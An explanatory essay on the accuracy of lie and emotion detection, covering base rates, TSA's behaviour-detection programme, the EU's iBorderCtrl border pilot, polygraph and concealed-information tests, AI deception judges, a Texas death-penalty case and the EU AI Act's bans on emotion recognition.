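In Matsumoto and Hwang's mock theft, 47.5% of liars and 8.3% of truth-tellers showed a brief negative expression. Suppose screeners achieved the same rates with 10,000 travellers, 10 of whom had ill intent. They would flag about 5 of the 10 and about 830 of the others, so roughly one flag in 170 would be correct. The general formula is:

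share of flags that are correct = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here s is the sensitivity, f is the false-positive rate and b is the base rate, which is 0.001 in this example.

The flags would still be informative. If officers searched 835 travellers at random, they would expect to include fewer than one of the 10, so choosing people by their expressions would be almost six times as effective. A flag could justify a second look at a bag, but if officers refused entry to everyone flagged, they would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

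For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one honest traveller in 2,100. To show that a system was that good, researchers would have to test about 6,000 honest people without a false alarm, and the mock theft analysis included 36. Adding a second test with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags to about one in 31, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's, and someone who is afraid of flying would probably look afraid both times.

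Lies are more common in job interviews. If 200 of 1,000 applicants lied about why they left their last job, the same test would flag 95 liars and 67 honest people, so 59% of the flags would be correct. An employer who relied on it would reject those 67 people and still miss more than half of the liars.

### Behaviour detection at US airports

The largest attempt to spot hidden intent in public used human observers. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) trained officers to look for signs of stress, fear or deception in its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme. By 2012, SPOT had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports. *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the cost since 2007 at about $900 million.

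Officers who saw enough of the listed signs sent a passenger for extra questioning and a search. If they found something suspicious, or saw more signs, they called the police. At 49 airports over two years, this happened as follows:

| Stage | Passengers | Share of those referred |
|---|---|---|
| Referred for extra screening | 61,000 | 100% |
| Passed on to police | 8,700 | 14% |
| Arrested | 365 | 0.6% |

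The 0.6% figure is therefore correct, but people often misreport what it measures. Burgoon, for example, describes all 61,000 as referrals to law enforcement, when only some were. About 4% of the passengers who were referred to law enforcement were arrested.

The figure also doesn't measure how often officers identified a terrorist. TSA's database listed reasons for arrest such as false documents, drugs, outstanding warrants and immigration status. Security Magazine's *Airport Security Units Missed Terrorists* (2010) reports that about 1,100 arrests were made in an earlier period, none for terrorism, and that at least 16 known terrorists had passed through airports with trained officers, though those officers may never have observed them. A TSA document obtained by The Intercept (2015) shows that nearly 90% of the arrests in one five-week period at a major airport in 2007 were for being in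 the country illegally. Someone without papers has good reason to fear a uniformed officer, so the officers may have detected real fear but misjudged its cause.

A fairer test would compare SPOT with random selection. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs TSA, hired a contractor to do this in 2007, and the study appeared in 2011. It found that SPOT identified substantially more high-risk passengers, such as people with false documents, than random selection did. But officers knew which passengers had been selected at random, and they applied different criteria when deciding whom to send to the police. When GAO reanalysed the data, 18 of 41 signs were more common among passengers with at least one high-risk outcome, and 20 were more common among passengers without one. GAO warned that the records were unreliable, so its reanalysis does not show which signs work.

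Officers also differed greatly in how often they saw something suspicious. *Aviation Security*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Lord, 2013), reports that officers made from 0 to 26 referrals per 160 hours of work. TSA assumed in its planning that an officer could meaningfully assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds.

Homeland Security objected that most research on lie detection did not resemble airport screening. GAO replied that the 400 or so studies it had considered, in which people averaged about 54% accuracy, included high-stakes cases such as police interviews with an accused murderer. The department also said SPOT looked for fear and stress, not lies or terrorist acts. But TSA wrote in its own strategic plan that behaviour detection "must be dedicated to finding individuals with the intent to do harm". Detecting fear would justify the programme only if fearful passengers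 were more likely to be dangerous.

TSA cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and ended the standalone programme in 2017, according to GAO. TSA gave GAO 178 sources to support the shorter list, which included how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of the sources were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three sources provided valid evidence, and they supported eight of the 36 signs.

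### A virtual border guard in Europe

The European Union spent about 4.5 million euros on iBorderCtrl, a project that replaced the human observer with software. Before their journey, travellers used their own webcams to answer questions from an animated border guard, and a real guard later saw a risk score. The project ran from 2016 to 2019 and tested the system in Hungary, Latvia and Greece.

*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes how the lie detector works. Neural networks find the head and eyes in each video frame and detect states such as a half-closed left eye. The software summarises 38 channels of this data over each second of video, and a final network gives that second a score from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive). The software then averages the scores for each answer. It classifies the answer as deceptive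 if the average is at least 0.05 and truthful if it is −0.05 or less, and leaves anything in between unclassified.

O'Shea and colleagues call the movements "microgestures" and distinguish them from microexpressions, because the software does not treat them as signs of any particular emotion. It learns from examples which combinations of movements occur during lies. The method therefore doesn't depend on a disputed theory of emotion, but the examples have to represent the travellers and lies found at real borders.

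The examples came from 32 volunteers. Fifteen packed a suitcase with harmless items and answered 13 questions truthfully. The other 17 received a false identity and had a forbidden item hidden in their suitcase, such as soap powder used as fake drugs. Some also watched a video about turning a disease into a weapon, which could affect a person's face even if they told the truth afterwards.

The software was about 97% accurate when video of the same people appeared in both training and testing. On new people, it was right 76% of the time for truth-tellers and 74% for liars. These are averages from nine tests, each with one truth-teller and one liar. The liars' scores ranged from 10% to 100%, and the 95% interval for their average extends down to about 47%, so the result is compatible with guessing. The researchers had also adjusted the cutoffs by hand using data from the same experiment.

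A reporter later tried the system before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. According to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), she answered 16 questions honestly, and the software judged four of her answers to be lies. One case is weak evidence of an error rate, but this one is in line with the laboratory results. If the software misjudged 24% of truthful answers, it would misjudge an average of about four of an honest traveller's 16 answers. If the errors were independent, only about one honest traveller in 90 would have no answers misjudged.

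In *Borderline decisions?*, Minkin and Brandner (2024) argue that a lie detector could be justified even if psychologists disputed its theory, provided it was accurate enough to improve on the guards it assists. They doubt that iBorderCtrl is accurate enough, since one study found that trained parole officers were 76.7% accurate at detecting lies. But the officers and the software judged different lies, so the comparison is weak evidence. A useful trial would have guards judge the same travellers with and without the software.

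The border pilots might have provided better evidence, but Minkin and Brandner note that the results are not public. CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the EU's own summary, calls some results "very interesting and promising" but gives no accuracy for the lie detector. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents. De Bandt's *Breyer Case* reports that the EU's highest court dismissed his appeal for fuller access in September 2023.

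Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) criticise the idea of "biomarkers of deceit", a term that makes lying sound like a disease with a measurable sign. In a list of frequently asked questions quoted in Techdirt's *EU Funded Automated Deception Detection Border Security Project Concludes* (2023), the project eventually acknowledged that the system could produce false positives and that a wrong result could prejudice a guard against a traveller. It also said there were no plans to deploy the system.

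### The polygraph

The polygraph is much older, and researchers have tested it far more thoroughly. It records breathing, blood pressure, pulse and usually sweating while an examiner asks questions. No bodily response is unique to lying, so examiners compare a person's responses to different questions.

In the usual polygraph format, the comparison-question test, the examiner asks some questions about the crime, such as "Did you take the $100 cheque?", and some vague, uncomfortable ones, such as "Before this year, did you ever take something that wasn't yours?" The examiner wants everyone to answer no to the vague questions but feel unsure that the answer is true. In theory, a thief will react more strongly to the question about the cheque, and an innocent person to the vague one.

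The theory fails if an innocent suspect fears the accusation that could send her to prison more than she fears the vague questions. She may react most strongly to the question about the cheque even though she is answering it truthfully. A guilty suspect can exploit the same comparison by biting his tongue or doing mental arithmetic during the vague questions to increase his response to them.

In its 2003 report, the National Research Council examined 57 polygraph studies. On its accuracy index, where 0.5 is chance, the median score was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in the few field studies. The council concluded that tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" among people not trained to beat them. But it judged the quality of the research to be low. Field studies can also exaggerate accuracy, because researchers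 often rely on confessions to establish who lied. If an innocent person fails and never confesses, or a guilty person passes and the police stop investigating, the error may never enter the data.

The council was much more critical of using polygraphs to screen employees. It considered 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test that scored 0.90 on its index. If examiners set the cutoff to catch eight of the spies, almost 1,600 innocent employees would also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 innocent employees failed, eight of the 10 spies would pass.

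Screening can still prompt admissions, because people who believe the machine works may confess before or after the test. This helps investigators, but a convincing fake could have the same effect, so confessions do not show that the polygraph detects lies. Since 1988, US law has barred most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests. The law also covers similar devices used to judge honesty, so an employer could not avoid it just by replacing the polygraph with a wristband.

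### Detecting recognition instead of lies

The concealed information test uses the same sensors to detect recognition rather than lying. Suppose police have kept secret that a thief took a silver watch. They ask a suspect whether the stolen item was a ring, a camera, a silver watch, a necklace or a phone. To an innocent person, all five should seem equally plausible. The thief will recognise the watch, and recognition tends to increase sweating, dampen breathing and slow the heart for a few seconds.

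This design gives a known false-positive rate if the details are secret. An innocent person has a one-in-five chance of reacting most strongly to the correct item. With six such questions, the chance of doing so on at least four is about 1.7%. Fear of the police should raise responses to all the items, so it is less of a problem than in the comparison-question test.

In 2014, Ewout Meijer and colleagues combined the results of many of these experiments. The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, between people who knew the details and people who did not. The last column converts this difference into the chance that a randomly chosen person who knew the details would score higher than one who did not, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

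| Signal | Difference | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Brain response (P300) | 1.89 | 91% |
| Skin conductance | 1.55 | 86% |
| Breathing | 1.11 | 78% |
| Heart rate | 0.89 | 74% |

These are strong results for bodily signals, but most come from laboratories, where experimenters control who knows what. In a real case, a thief may not have noticed the details, and an innocent person may have read about them, heard them from an investigator or witnessed the crime. Japanese police use the test routinely, so it can be practical, but it needs a crime with known details, so it cannot screen travellers for unspecified bad intentions.

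Concealed information tests have been less successful with cameras than with electrodes. In one experiment that Burgoon describes, software that analysed people's faces during the test classified fewer than 56% of them correctly.

### Can AI tell who is lying?

The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, published on 2 December 2026, argues that AI is no better at spotting liars than people are. Some of the best evidence comes from 12 experiments that David Markowitz and Timothy Levine published in 2025, with more than 19,000 simulated AI judges. In one interrogation task, the AI correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, which is about 53% accuracy if there are equal numbers of each. The AI called most people liars in that task, but it tended to believe people when judging what they said about their friends.

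At those rates, screening the 10,000 travellers from the earlier example would flag about nine of the 10 with ill intent and roughly 8,000 honest people. More capable models have appeared since those experiments, so the figures do not reflect the best that AI can do now. But even a better model cannot detect a sign of lying that the video does not contain.

Some software outperforms people on narrower tasks. In 2024, Alicia von Schenk and colleagues trained a program on short written statements about people's weekend plans, half of them false. It classified about two-thirds of the statements correctly, while human judges did no better than chance. The program analysed only words, so its result is not evidence that faces or bodies reveal hidden feelings. For speech, O'Shea and colleagues report that programs in a 2016 competition scored about 67%, where guessing would score 50%. They also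 report that voice stress analysis, an older method based on tiny tremors in the voice, performs no better than chance.

Von Schenk's experiment also showed that such a program can change people's behaviour. Without it, participants rarely accused anyone of lying, perhaps because false accusations have bad social consequences. When the program was available, only a minority chose to see its prediction, but those who did usually followed predictions of a lie. A border guard using such a program might likewise challenge an honest traveller he would otherwise have let through.

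### When demeanour becomes evidence

People can mistake distress for guilt without using a sensor. In 2008, a Texas jury sentenced Melissa Lucio to death for killing her two-year-old daughter, Mariah. Lucio said that Mariah had fallen down a flight of stairs two days before she died. On the night of the death, officers questioned Lucio, who was pregnant with twins, for about five hours. She repeatedly denied killing her daughter, then accepted responsibility for some of the girl's injuries.

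A Texas Ranger who had questioned Lucio told the jury that her slumped posture and lack of eye contact had shown him she was guilty. But an innocent mother might also slump and look down a few hours after her child's death. The Ranger's inference would be sound only if guilty mothers did this much more often than innocent ones in the same situation, and nobody had measured that. Lucio had also survived years of abuse, and the judge did not let a psychologist explain to the jury how that could have affected her behaviour under questioning.

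A Texas appeals court stopped her execution in April 2022, two days before it was due. In October 2024, the judge who had presided over her trial found that she was innocent and recommended overturning the conviction. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals will make the final decision.

A machine would not necessarily have protected Lucio. A wristband would probably have recorded high arousal, and the officers could have taken that as confirmation. A concealed information test would also have helped little, because she already knew about her daughter's injuries.

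### What European law bans

According to the law firm Wiggin, the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, unless their use is intended for medical or safety reasons. The act's preamble gives the systems' weak scientific basis as one reason for the ban. The European Commission's guidelines extend the workplace ban to recruitment, so an employer could not use AI to infer a job applicant's fear from her face or pulse.

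The ban applies to inferring emotions, not to using sensors. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that concluding a person is happy counts as emotion recognition, but merely detecting their smile does not. In 2020, a Canon subsidiary set the doors of its Beijing office to open when someone smiled, according to Northeastern Global News. In Europe, such a door might fall outside the ban because it need not infer what anyone feels, although it pressures employees to look cheerful.

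Under the guidelines, pain and fatigue count as physical states, not emotions. A system may therefore detect tiredness in pilots to prevent accidents, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. Call centres may analyse customers' emotions. The ban also does not cover systems that infer emotions from written text alone, because text is not biometric data.

The legal distinction is clear but harder to apply to bodily signals. A camera that monitors a driver's eyelids for fatigue can also record a frown that another program uses to infer anger. Stress is even harder to classify because the word can mean either physical strain or a feeling. The guidelines exclude general monitoring of workers' stress from medical and safety uses, and give a system for detecting burnout as an example of what remains banned.

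In July 2026, the EU amended the act through European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The complete text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments delay some rules but, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains, leave the existing bans in place. The timetable is now:

| Use of AI | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
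| Emotion recognition where it is allowed | Operators must generally inform the people exposed to it | 2 August 2026 |
| Emotion recognition where it is allowed, including police and border lie detectors | Rules for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |

The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk AI, including in employment, education and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date.

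The act therefore bans an employer from using AI to look for fear in an applicant's face but allows a border force to use it to look for deception in a traveller's. Governments may consider border security important enough to justify the difference. But liars are probably much rarer among travellers than among job applicants, so a larger share of the border force's flags would be wrong, and a wrong flag could harm a refugee more than a job applicant.

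### Consent and privacy

Uses that the AI Act allows may still break other laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the example of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires organisations to have a legal basis for using personal data. Consent counts as a legal basis only if people can refuse without harm. A job applicant who declines to wear a sensor may reasonably expect to be rejected, and a traveller may fear that refusing will look suspicious.

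iBorderCtrl's website said that, because the test was voluntary, problems with discrimination and human dignity "therefore cannot occur". But volunteering does not make software equally accurate for everyone. If the lie detector made more mistakes with women, for example, a woman who agreed to the test would still be more likely to face an unfair check. Travellers did not usually see their results either. The Intercept's reporter obtained hers only by making a formal request for her data, which few travellers would know how to do.

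Another problem with continuous monitoring is that one person's consent does not cover everyone nearby. *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings* (Toohey, 2026) describes a device patented by Meta that would record sound all day and infer the wearer's emotions from cues such as sighs and laughter. One stated purpose is to adjust workout suggestions. The device would also log the wearer's location, the objects around them and the times they took medication.

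A patent does not mean that Meta will sell the device, but such a product could reveal much more than a mood. If someone sighed every time she visited her mother, the combined record would suggest something about their relationship, and the mother might never have agreed to the recording. The inference could also be wrong, since people sigh when tired or relieved. Even a false record of unhappiness could affect the wearer if an insurer or the other side in a divorce obtained it.

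### Where the benefits are more plausible

Some uses avoid most of these difficulties. Suppose a system checks lorry drivers for fatigue during 1,000 half-hour periods at night, and they are dangerously drowsy in 200 of them. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, it would give 160 correct warnings and 80 false ones. Two-thirds of the warnings would be right, far more than at the airport, because drowsiness is common on night drives. A false warning would make the driver take a short break, which is less serious than being detained.

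Researchers can check fatigue more directly than ill intent, by measuring how long a driver's eyes stay closed or whether the vehicle drifts out of its lane. In a hospital, a sensor signal could prompt a nurse to examine a silent patient, but the absence of a signal should not be a reason to withhold pain relief.

A stress wristband could be acceptable on similar terms if the office worker chose to wear it and her employer never saw the data. She could compare its readings with how her day had gone and stop using it if it didn't help. Her employer couldn't make that comparison, and might hold a high reading against her even if it came from climbing stairs.
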